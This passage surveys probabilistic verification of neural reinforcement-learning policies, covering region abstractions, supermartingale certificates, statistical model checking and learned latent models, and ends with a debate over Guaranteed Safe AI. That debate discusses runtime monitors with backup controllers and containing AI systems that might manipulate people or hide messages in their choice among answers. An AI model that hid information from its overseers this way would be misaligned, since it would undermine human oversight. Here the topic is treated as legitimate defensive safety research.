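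The bounds are valid only because the MDP leaves every choice unresolved. *Spatio-temporal Value Semantics-based Abstraction for Dense Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Du and Zhao, 2024) instead assigns each transition a weighted average of the probabilities in the grouped states. This produces a compact model for PRISM, but an average does not bound the risk from the worst state in a group.

### MOSAIC

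Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to trained networks that pick one action in each state. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, needs a deterministic model of the physics and a fault model, which supplies the randomness. In their experiments, each action took effect twice with probability 0.2. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Cover the possible initial states with boxes. A box gives each variable an interval.
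2. Split each box into smaller ones until the network takes the same action throughout each.
3. For each smaller box and each possible fault, compute a new box that contains every state the agent could reach.
4. Repeat for the new boxes, up to $k$ steps, but stop at any box that contains a failure state.
5. Use PRISM to compute the maximum probability of reaching such a box within $k$ steps.

For step 2, MOSAIC adds a final layer to the network. The layer's output is negative where the network picks action $a$ and positive where it does not. Like a step-wise verifier, the algorithm then bounds this output over the box. If the bounds do not determine the output's sign, the algorithm cuts the box in half along its longest side and tests both halves. The boundary between two actions rarely runs parallel to the sides of a box, so some boxes remain undecided however small they get. The algorithm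 therefore stops at a set precision. For the final bound to be valid, the MDP has to allow every action that is still possible in an undecided box.

The result is an upper bound because one way of making the MDP's choices follows the true state from box to box. Under those choices, the MDP fails at least as often as the real system, since a box counts as failing if any state in it does. The maximum over all choices is at least as high. The bound is often too high because the new boxes in step 3 also contain states that the agent cannot reach. If an initial box has an unacceptable bound, MOSAIC splits it and rebuilds that part of the MDP.

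Bacci and Parker tested the algorithm on two balancing tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart. The networks had three layers of 64 neurons. MOSAIC handled up to seven steps, whereas training episodes lasted up to 1,000. The pendulum's MDP had about 160,000 states at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting. Its analysis took roughly 50 minutes. The cart's MDP had about 75,000 states, and its analysis took about 30 minutes.

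The output is a map of the initial states with a bound for each box. The bound was 0 for part of the pendulum's map, which proves that the pendulum cannot fail from there within seven steps, even with faults. Splitting the boxes enlarged this area.

### Policies that choose at random

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to networks that give each action a probability. These probabilities usually change continuously from state to state, so they vary within a region however finely the state space is split. The abstraction is therefore an interval MDP, which gives each transition a range of probabilities, as in the board game with a biased die.

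To find the ranges, the method first bounds the network's raw outputs. The last layer produces a number $z_i$ for each action $i$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

Each hidden neuron computes $\max(0,z)$. A variable with value 0 or 1 can record whether the neuron is off or on, and everything else in the network up to the softmax is linear. A mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program with some whole-number variables, can therefore find the lowest value $\ell_i$ and the highest value $u_i$ of each output over a region. Since $p_j$ rises with $z_j$ and falls with the other outputs,

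$$\frac{e^{\ell_j}}{e^{\ell_j}+\sum_{i\ne j}e^{u_i}}\;\le\;p_j\;\le\;\frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_j}+\sum_{i\ne j}e^{\ell_i}}.$$

(The paper prints $1-\ell_i$ in place of $\ell_i$ in the upper bound. This is apparently a slip, because the result would not always be an upper bound.)

These bounds treat the outputs as if they varied independently. Suppose the output for "fast" ranges from −1 to 0 and the output for "slow" from 0 to 1. The formula then bounds the probability of acting fast between 0.12 and 0.5. But if the output for "slow" is always exactly 1 higher than the output for "fast", the true probability is 0.27 in every state.

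### A two-region example

Suppose the input to the delivery robot's network is how many seconds late the robot is, and the robot acts fast more often when it is late. The robot starts somewhere in the region "early", where it acts fast with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. If a slow attempt fails, the robot moves to the region "late", where it acts fast with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The operator wants to know the probability of harm within two attempts.

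With one attempt left, the probability of harm from "late" is some number $v$ between $0.1\cdot0.6=0.06$ and $0.1\cdot0.9=0.09$. If the robot acts fast with probability $q$ on its first attempt, the total probability of harm is

$$0.1q+(1-q)\cdot0.5\,v.$$

This increases with $v$, and with $q$ because $0.5v$ is below 0.1. The lowest value is therefore $0.02+0.8\cdot0.03=0.044$, and the highest is $0.04+0.6\cdot0.045=0.067$.

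A limit of 0.07 therefore holds for every starting state in the region, and a limit of 0.04 fails for every one. A limit of 0.06 is undecided. The engineer can split "early" at the point where the network acts fast with probability 0.25:

| Starting region | Probability of acting fast | Probability of harm | Limit of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of "early" | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.044 to 0.067 | undecided |
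| earlier part | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.044 to 0.059 | proved |
| later part | 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.048 to 0.067 | undecided |

Splitting the later part again, or splitting "late", would narrow the remaining range.

When an action in an interval MDP has more than two outcomes, the chosen probabilities must still add up to 1. To find the worst case, an algorithm gives every outcome its minimum probability and then assigns the remainder to the most dangerous outcomes first. The published proof of the upper bound omits this condition and uses the top of every interval at once. The theorem is still true, because the same induction works with the network's actual probabilities, which lie within the intervals and add up to 1.

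Bacci and Parker compute only upper bounds. For a lower bound, the algorithm would have to minimise over all choices and all probabilities, and count a region as failing only if every state in it fails.

### How tight the bounds are

The 2022 method splits a region until the upper and lower bounds on each action's probability differ by less than a threshold, which the table below calls the spread. Integer programs are slow to solve, so the method first samples 1,000 states from the region. If the action probabilities at those states already differ too much, it splits the region immediately, using the samples to help choose where to cut. It never uses samples alone to decide when to stop splitting, so an unlucky sample may waste time but cannot make the final bound invalid.

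Regions can be rectangles, octagons or more general polyhedra. Octagons often fit the reachable states better than rectangles because they have diagonal sides. The method can save time by merging a new region into an earlier one that contains it, but this usually loosens the bound.

The three test tasks were keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, avoiding hitting the car ahead under adaptive cruise control, and balancing a pendulum. The networks had two hidden layers, each with 32 neurons for the ball task and 64 for the others. Most horizons were the longest the method could handle in three hours.

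| Task | Steps | Shape | Spread | Merging | Regions | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 |
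| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

The rows for the ball show why a high upper bound is not evidence of danger. They describe the same task and starting states, and the octagons prove that the ball cannot fail within 20 steps. The bound of 0.63 arises only because the rectangles grew large enough to overlap the unsafe states. An operator who read 0.63 as an estimate of the risk would have rejected a policy that is safe for those 20 steps in this model.

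The smallest valid bound is the one to use, so the cruise-control policy fails within seven steps with probability at most 0.031, and it may never fail. More flexible shapes do not always give tighter bounds. With merging and a spread of 0.33, polyhedra chosen to fit the cruise-control network's decisions gave a bound of 0.47, while octagons gave 0.078.

An engineer can check whether a high bound reflects a real danger by computing the failure probability from individual starting states. The ball's policy has two actions, so 20 steps produce at most $2^{20}$ (about a million) histories from each start. If one start fails with probability 0.2, the danger is real and splitting cannot remove it. If every start the engineer tries has a failure probability near 0, splitting further is worthwhile.

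### Certificates without regions

A supermartingale certificate avoids dividing up the state space. It is a function $V$ whose expected value never rises as the system runs. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, build on a rule of this kind that dates from the 1960s. Let $I$ be a set of states without harm, and let $V$ be a function that is never negative, such that

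- $V(s)\ge1$ for every state $s$ outside $I$, and
- $\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s]\le V(s)$ for every state $s$ in $I$, where $s'$ is the next state.

Then the probability that a run from $s_0$ ever leaves $I$ is at most $V(s_0)$.

To see why, we can freeze each run when it leaves $I$. The expected value of $V$ still never rises, so after $n$ steps it is at most $V(s_0)$. Since $V$ is at least 1 on runs that have left $I$ and at least 0 on the others, the probability of having left by step $n$ is at most $V(s_0)$ for every $n$. On a finite model, the second condition is the inequality from the linear program for maximum probabilities, applied to a single policy.

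One example from Abate and colleagues is a gambler who wins 1 with probability 0.51 and loses 1 with probability 0.49 in each round, and stops at 0. Take $V(x)=(49/51)^x$, which equals 1 at 0. For a positive amount $x$, the expected value after one round is

$$0.51\left(\tfrac{49}{51}\right)^{x+1}+0.49\left(\tfrac{49}{51}\right)^{x-1}=(0.49+0.51)\left(\tfrac{49}{51}\right)^x=V(x).$$

The probability of going broke is therefore at most 0.67 for a gambler who starts with 10 and at most 0.018 for one who starts with 100. This calculation covers infinitely many states and any number of rounds, whereas the region methods stopped at 20 steps.

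Proving a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target requires another function, one that falls by a fixed amount per step on average while the run stays in $I$ and has not reached the target. Because this function cannot become negative in $I$, it cannot fall forever, so a run that stays in $I$ must reach the target. For the gambler, $I$ can contain the amounts below $y$, and the function can be $y-x$, which falls by 0.02 per round on average. From a start of 10, this proves that the gambler goes broke with probability at least 0.62 for $y=50$ and 0.6702 for $y=200$. The true value is about 0.6703.

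### Certificates for temporal formulas

Omega-regular properties are requirements on infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise, including all LTL formulas. An earlier paper by Abate and colleagues, *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024), gave certificates for these properties only when they hold with probability 1. Their later work extends the certificates to any probability, as does *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025), by Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues. Both methods combine the system with an automaton for the formula, bound the probability of leaving a safe set, and prove that a run which stays in the set satisfies the formula with probability 1.

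For the safe set, Henzinger and colleagues use a function that starts at or below a negative number $\eta$ and is at least 0 in every unsafe state. While it is negative, it must fall by at least $\epsilon$ per step on average, and its possible changes must lie in an interval of width $M$. The probability that it ever reaches 0 is then at most $e^{8\epsilon\eta/M^2}$.

Their example is a random walk on the real line that starts between 2 and 3 and moves by a random amount between −2 and 1 at each step. If it passes 100, it stays there forever. The function $-9+\tfrac{5}{16}x$ starts below $\eta=-8$ and falls by $\epsilon=\tfrac{5}{32}$ per step on average, with $M=1$. It reaches 0 at $x=28.8$, so the walk gets that far with probability at most $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. The second part of the certificate shows that a walk that stays below this point keeps returning to zero or below.

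Henzinger and colleagues' tool proved a probability of 0.9999 for six properties of this walk, and found controllers that achieve the same probability for five properties of a similar one. Each property took between 0.35 seconds and three minutes on a laptop. Abate and colleagues also compute upper bounds, by finding certificates for the negated formula. For a gambler who has 50 and wants to reach 100 before falling below 10, they use polynomials of degree 2 to bound the probability between 0.61 and 1 in about 5 seconds, and polynomials of degree 5 to bound it between 0.807 and 0.880 in 59 seconds. The exact value is about 0.828.

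If the solver runs out of time or finds no solution, Henzinger and colleagues' tool returns "Unknown", because the property may hold even if no certificate of the required form exists. For example, a gambler who bets 1 per round on a fair coin is certain to go broke eventually, but the expected number of rounds is infinite. No nonnegative function of the gambler's money can therefore fall by a fixed average amount per round from every starting amount. Limiting $I$ to amounts below $y$ makes a certificate possible. If the gambler has $x$, the probability of leaving $I$ is at most $x/y$, and $y^2-x^2$ falls by 1 per round on average within $I$. A gambler who starts with 10 therefore goes broke with probability at least $1-10/y$, which is 0.99 for $y=1{,}000$.

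Neither of the 2025 papers tests a neural policy. Their theory covers neural policies, but their algorithms search for polynomial certificates and assume a polynomial controller. A network of $\max(0,z)$ neurons is piecewise linear, and even the small networks in the region experiments may have too many pieces for these algorithms. Abate and colleagues cite other work that learns certificates instead, but a verifier still has to check each one, as with the learned safe sets that Marzari and colleagues discuss.

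## Statistical guarantees from sampled runs and learned models

Statistical model checking needs only a way to produce runs, such as a simulator, whereas exact checking needs a hand-written finite model, and the region and certificate methods need equations for the environment. The engineer runs the policy $n$ times and uses the fraction $q'$ of runs that satisfy a path formula to estimate the true probability $q$. *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022) gives the usual form of the guarantee as $\Pr(|q'-q|>\varepsilon)<\delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the user accepts and $1-\delta$ is the confidence.

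### How many runs are enough

The number of runs follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Score each run 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the total. For any $t>0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(S-nq\ge n\varepsilon)\le e^{-tn\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t(S-nq)}\big].$$

The runs are independent, so the expectation is a product of $n$ factors, one per run. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most $e^{t^2/8}$ when scores lie between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore $e^{n(t^2/8-t\varepsilon)}$, which is smallest at $t=4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound holds for underestimates, so

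$$\Pr(|q'-q|\ge\varepsilon)\le2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{and it is enough that}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 0.01 at 99 per cent confidence, $n\ge\ln(200)/0.0002$, which is 26,492 runs.

| Error | Confidence | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 738 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 26,492 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 38,005 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 2,649,159 |

The required number of runs grows much faster with the desired precision than with the desired confidence, and it does not depend on the size of the model. A simulator needs to store only the current run, so, as Klauck points out, the method uses constant memory and works even when the model has infinitely many states. COOL-MC could not check a collision-avoidance policy on a 12×12 grid, but 26,492 runs would be enough to estimate the policy's probability of a collision within 100 steps.

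Expected rewards need more runs because the error grows in proportion to the range of possible totals. Under "slow once, then fast", the delivery robot's total reward lies between −2 and 4, so 26,492 runs give an error of 0.06, compared with 0.01 for a probability. Under always-slow, a run can take any number of steps and the total has no lower limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply unless the engineer limits the length of a run.

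Sampling also requires a fixed policy. Klauck notes that many statistical tools accept an MDP with open choices and resolve them automatically, often uniformly at random. For the delivery robot, a tool that chooses uniformly would estimate a success probability of about 0.933, which lies between the minimum (0.9) and maximum (1) over all policies.

### Rare failures and endless runs

Suppose the operator needs each delivery to be harmless with probability 0.99999, the threshold derived earlier from a 1 per cent chance of harm in 1,000 deliveries. Estimating this probability to within 0.00001 at 99 per cent confidence would take about 26 billion runs by Hoeffding's formula. A direct test needs far fewer, since 460,515 harmless runs in a row support the requirement with 99 per cent confidence. But a robot with half the permitted risk would pass this test only one time in ten, because it would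 probably harm someone during the test. An engineer who wants such robots to pass reliably has to allow a few failures and do many more runs. In general, the number of runs grows in inverse proportion to the probability of failure.

Requirements without a time limit cause a different problem because every simulated run has to stop. If a robot makes deliveries forever, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, then harm is certain in the long run, but 99.9 per cent of simulations of 1,000 deliveries will show none. Longer simulations would expose this risk but not one a million times smaller.

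For "eventually done", the fraction of runs that have succeeded by the cut-off gives a lower bound, and counting the undecided runs as successes gives an upper bound. These bounds can be far apart. If the slow action succeeds with probability 0.0001 per step, about 90 per cent of runs that always choose it are still undecided after 1,000 steps.

### Deep Statistical Model Checking

Klauck's thesis applies statistical model checking to trained networks, an approach called Deep Statistical Model Checking. A statistical model checker samples runs from the Markov chain that the network induces. The test environment is Racetrack, where a car must cross a map to a goal line without crashing.

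The experiments estimate the probability of crashing or reaching the goal from each cell of the map and display the results as a heat map. Unlike an average return, the heat map shows where a policy is unreliable. Klauck compared networks across training stages and noise levels, and compared training from the normal start with training from random positions on a ring-shaped map. Klauck also analyzed a hand-coded controller in the same way. The TraceVis viewer displays individual runs, including unsafe driving near the goal line and a crash in a turn.

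Further experiments measured running time on larger maps for good, middling and bad policies. Klauck concludes that the technique is lightweight and can handle large networks and large state spaces together. But with 1,000 starting cells and 99 per cent confidence for each, up to ten estimates could be expected to miss their error bound. To be 99 per cent confident in all 1,000 estimates at once, an engineer needs $\delta=0.00001$ for each cell, which takes 61,031 runs per cell instead of 26,492.

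### Bayesian model checking

Hoeffding's formula fixes the number of runs in advance. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, instead update a probability distribution over the policy's unknown success probability $p$ after every run. They begin with a uniform distribution, which treats all values of $p$ as equally likely. After $s$ runs that satisfy the requirement and $v$ that violate it, the updated distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(s+1,v+1)$. The confidence that the policy meets a requirement $p\ge p_{\text{req}}$ is the part of this distribution above $p_{\text{req}}$:

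$$c=\int_{p_{\text{req}}}^1\mathrm{Beta}(p;\,s+1,\,v+1)\,dp.$$

If all $s$ sampled runs succeed, the confidence that the success probability is at least $p_{\text{req}}$ is $c=1-p_{\text{req}}^{\,s+1}$. If the robot must finish its task with probability at least 0.95, 58 successes without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that it meets this requirement. If one run fails, the robot needs 91 successes for the same confidence.

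Belzner and Wirsing's algorithm accepts the policy as soon as $c$ reaches the required confidence and rejects it as soon as $1-c$ does. They describe the required confidence as a limit on the rate of wrong verdicts. This limit holds on average if policies are distributed as the uniform prior assumes, but not for each policy. Suppose the required probability and the required confidence are both 0.95, and the robot succeeds with probability 0.97. The algorithm rejects this good policy if any of the first six runs fails, which happens about 17 per cent of the time.

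A worse fault with stricter requirements is that the algorithm can reject every policy after one run, even a successful one. If $p_{\text{req}}$ is 0.99, a single success gives only $c=1-0.99^2\approx0.02$, because the uniform prior gives a 1 per cent chance that a given policy meets the requirement. Setting a minimum number of runs would solve this.

Belzner and Wirsing also use the confidence during training. Their learning algorithm gives more weight to reward when the confidence is high and to safety when it is low. They report that in two test tasks, Particle Dance and Obstacle Run, the algorithm found policies that met their probability bounds with the required confidence. The agent can still behave unsafely while it learns. The final check needs fresh runs, and repeated checks need a correction, because if an engineer tests 100 inadequate policies and each has a 5 per cent chance of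 passing, about five will pass.

### Checking a learned model

Sampling answers one question at a time. If an engineer could learn a small model of the environment from the same runs, a model checker could answer many questions about it. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, do this for environments with continuous states and unknown dynamics. Their method learns four things together:

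- an encoder $\phi$, which maps each real state to one of finitely many "latent" states
- a latent MDP, with its own transition probabilities and rewards
- a decoder, which turns latent actions into real ones
- a "distilled" policy on the latent states, which imitates the original network.

The distilled policy can run in the real environment because the encoder translates the agent's observations and the decoder translates the policy's actions. It can also run in the latent MDP, where a model checker can analyse it.

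Two numbers measure how well the models agree. The reward loss $L_R$ is the average difference between the real reward and the latent reward. The transition loss $L_P$ is the average Wasserstein distance between the real distribution of the next latent state and the predicted one. The Wasserstein distance is the least amount of probability, weighted by how far it moves, that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Both losses are averaged over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run.

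Let $V$ be a discounted value in the real environment and $\bar V$ the corresponding value in the latent MDP. The results of Delgrange and colleagues imply

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|V(s)-\bar V(\phi(s))\big|\;\le\;K\,\frac{L_R+\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $K$ is 1 for the discounted probability of reaching a target and $1/(1-\gamma)$ for discounted reward. The denominator appears because the models can diverge a little at every step, and the discounted errors add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the error of one step. With no reward loss, a transition loss of 0.001 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound for a target is 0.099. An average latent value of 0.97 then guarantees a real average of at least 0.87.

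Delgrange and colleagues report that their method distils policies up to ten times faster than an earlier one based on variational auto-encoders, and that the latent models are generally more accurate. The distilled policies matched and sometimes outperformed the original networks. Delgrange and colleagues also verified properties about the time until failure on the latent models.

The guarantee has several limits:

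- It covers the distilled policy and not the original network, so the operator has to deploy the distilled one.
- It is an average over visited states. For two real states that share a latent state, the bound on their difference is the average bound multiplied by $1/\xi(s_1)+1/\xi(s_2)$, where $\xi(s)$ is the fraction of time spent in $s$. If each accounts for 1 per cent of the time, the bound of 0.099 becomes 19.8, which is useless for a probability.
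- It concerns discounted values. The discounted probability that always-slow delivers is about 0.98 for $\gamma=0.99$, although the actual probability is 1, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the bound grows without limit.
- The two losses are themselves estimates from sampled runs, so the bound holds only with a stated confidence.

The theory also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the agent keeps returning to all parts of the state space, and that the encoder never merges states with different labels. Tasks that restart after each episode can satisfy the second assumption. The third requires a reliable way to tell, for example, whether a real state counts as "hurt".

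### Why some objectives cannot be learned from samples

Without a discount, a general guarantee for learning LTL objectives is impossible. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) explain this with a small example in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*. An agent is in a safe state and wants to stay there forever. One of its two actions never leaves the safe state, and the other leaves it for good with a tiny probability $\delta$. The agent doesn't know which is which.

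Suppose a learning algorithm tries the actions $N$ times in total and $\delta=1/(100N)$. With probability at least 0.99, no failure occurs, so there is no evidence about which action is dangerous. Guessing is not good enough, because using the wrong action forever makes the probability of staying safe 0 instead of 1.

Mixing the actions doesn't help either. A run that never leaves the safe state takes at least one of the two actions infinitely often, and in the environment where that action is dangerous, the agent almost surely fails. For any policy, the probabilities of staying safe in the two environments therefore add up to at most 1. In at least one of them, the policy's probability of staying safe is at least 0.5 lower than the best policy's.

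A learning algorithm is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, with high probability, it outputs at most $N$ policies that are not close to optimal, where $N$ depends on the required accuracy and confidence and on the sizes of the model and formula. For LTL no such $N$ exists, because the failure probability $\delta$ could be small enough to make the algorithm exceed any given $N$. If the engineer knows from a source other than the samples that every possible transition has probability at least 0.001, the problem disappears in this example, because 4,603 tries of an action without a failure show with 99 per cent confidence that it is safe.

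Alur and colleagues study a version of LTL that discounts its temporal operators, so a run gets a value between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. "Eventually $p$" has value $\lambda^n$ if $p$ first holds at step $n$, and "always $p$" has value $1-\lambda^n$ if $p$ first fails at step $n$. With $\lambda=0.99$ and $\delta=0.0001$, always taking the dangerous action now has an expected value of about 0.990, compared with 1 for the safe action, so confusing the two lowers the expected value by only about 0.01. Events after about 460 steps change the value by less than 0.01, so the learner can ignore them, and Alur and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists.

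The discounted formula also means something different from the undiscounted one. A robot that is certain to hurt someone at step 1,000 gets a value of 0.99996 for "always not hurt", so an operator who read that value as a probability of safety would be misled.

Discounting can also make policies more complicated. The formula "always $p$ and eventually not $p$" is a contradiction in ordinary LTL. In discounted LTL with discount factor $\lambda$, if $p$ first fails at step $k$, the formula's value is the smaller of $1-\lambda^k$ and $\lambda^k$. For $\lambda=0.99$ this is highest at $k=69$, so the agent should keep $p$ true for 69 steps and then make it false, which takes enough memory to count the steps. If all operators share one discount factor, finite memory is always enough, and the formula can be converted to a discounted reward. With different factors, an optimal policy may need infinite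 memory, and as of 2023 there was no known algorithm for finding one, even when the model is given.

A fixed deadline also makes learning possible, but some different properties become equivalent. On finite runs, "$p$ keeps recurring" and "$p$ eventually holds forever" both mean that $p$ holds at the last step.

Another approach is to assume a prior over the unknown transition probabilities. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* adds the agent's current belief to the state and plans over this expanded state, which improved success rates and sample efficiency compared with model-free methods. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because a policy that is optimal on average under the prior can still perform poorly in the actual environment.

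### Can a proof cover the real world?

As the learnability example shows, data may fail to reveal a transition that decides whether a policy is safe. This problem is central to a dispute about using formal verification for advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against the specification before they can affect the world. The argument for this design is that testing cannot cover every input and future environment, whereas a proof can cover everything in the model.

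*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn such models and keep correcting them. The agent would derive its rewards from a specification, verify its policy during training, and continually estimate where its model is reliable. In an unfamiliar situation, a language model would write a new world model as a PRISM program, and a model checker would test it against the specification. The agent would then collect more data and repeat the process. The paper presents a research agenda and reports no experiments.

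In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data include none of the forklifts that use it. A model checker applied to this model would still confirm the prediction. Delgrange proposes marking rarely visited routes as uncertified, and notes that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the agent has explored everything.

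Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbol systems and not to the physical world. The software of the Perseverance lander, for example, came with a formal guarantee against certain internal faults, but this did not cover the landing or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Autonomous vehicles, despite heavy investment, do not come with a proof that they will not crash.

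Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a model can be correct without being exact if it includes every behaviour the real system might show. Suppose the operator knows only that acting fast causes harm with probability between 0.05 and 0.2. Checking an interval MDP then proves that the always-fast policy delivers with probability at least 0.8, whatever the true value is in that range.

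This answers part of Dickson's case, which wrongly assumes that useful guarantees need precise simulation and complete data about initial conditions. The bounds for neural policies in the previous section cover whole regions of starting states. But this answer holds only if the model includes every relevant behaviour, which a verifier cannot check. If a wet floor raises the probability of harm to 0.3, the proof is still valid for the model, but the robot is less safe than promised. The operator's evidence for the range has to come from physics or data. If it comes from 26,492 recorded deliveries, the final guarantee, though proved, depends on a statistical estimate that covers only conditions like those recorded.

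Broad models also give weak guarantees, as the wide range of results for the board game with a biased die showed. A comment on Ammann's post calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". That criticism is too strong for small systems, for which several of the methods described above produce useful bounds. For systems as complex as a city or a human body, neither side offers a worked example.

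Ammann adds a second defence, a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup controller when they differ. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests the model. This answers the same comment's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But a monitor helps only if the backup can still prevent harm, and the delivery robot can injure someone in one fast step, before any discrepancy appears. Ammann therefore describes a design that lets the main controller act only while the backup could still recover, which requires proofs over just a few steps. Those proofs also rely on a model to determine which states are recoverable.

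The two sides also disagree about how much the proposal promises. Dickson says its supporters believe in proofs of a 0 per cent failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may include probabilities of harm. This is a fair reading of the 2024 paper, and Ammann's reply also counts a proved upper bound of 1 per cent as a guarantee. On this reading, the proposal is closer to the probabilistic verification described here than to a promise of perfect safety.

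DNA synthesis is the most detailed test case in the exchange. Dickson argues that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that it is enough to check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and accepts that this would also block some useful therapies. A co-author of the 2024 paper, commenting on Ammann's post, describes a simpler rule, that a machine should make only sequences on an approved list. This rule avoids the biological simulation, and it is realistic to prove that software enforces it. However, experts still have to decide what belongs on the list, and nobody has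 proved that their decisions are right.

Ammann limits the approach to domains that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. This makes the proposal more plausible but narrows its use. The critical comment complains that supporters cite easy domains to argue that it is feasible and general AI to argue that it is important. The complaint has some force because Ammann wants to contain systems that could manipulate people, and another commenter asks how anyone would model human psychology conservatively enough to prove that such systems won't do so.

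Ammann responds partly by requiring a proof that each solution is the only correct one. An AI system can then only give that solution or decline, so it cannot hide a message in its choice among answers. Many tasks have no unique solution, and even the delivery robot has two policies that tie for the best reward under its 0.95 requirement. For such tasks, Ammann allows a weaker rule that limits how much information the choice can carry.

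The strongest evidence for the proposal comes from software. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, and a US military research programme that used formal methods to remove exploitable bugs. Such work used to be very labour-intensive, and Ammann expects AI to automate much of it. Hatfield-Dodds also favours AI tools for verified software but does not consider them a substitute for AI safety work. Better theorem provers reduce the work needed for a proof, but they provide no evidence that a model of the physical world is complete.

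The critical commenter calls the whole programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the position paper was less than a year old and funded projects had only begun. A convincing demonstration would be a physical system with a proved and usefully low bound on its failure rate, and a field test that could have refuted the bound. For a bound of 1 per cent, 459 independent runs without a failure would support it with 99 per cent confidence.
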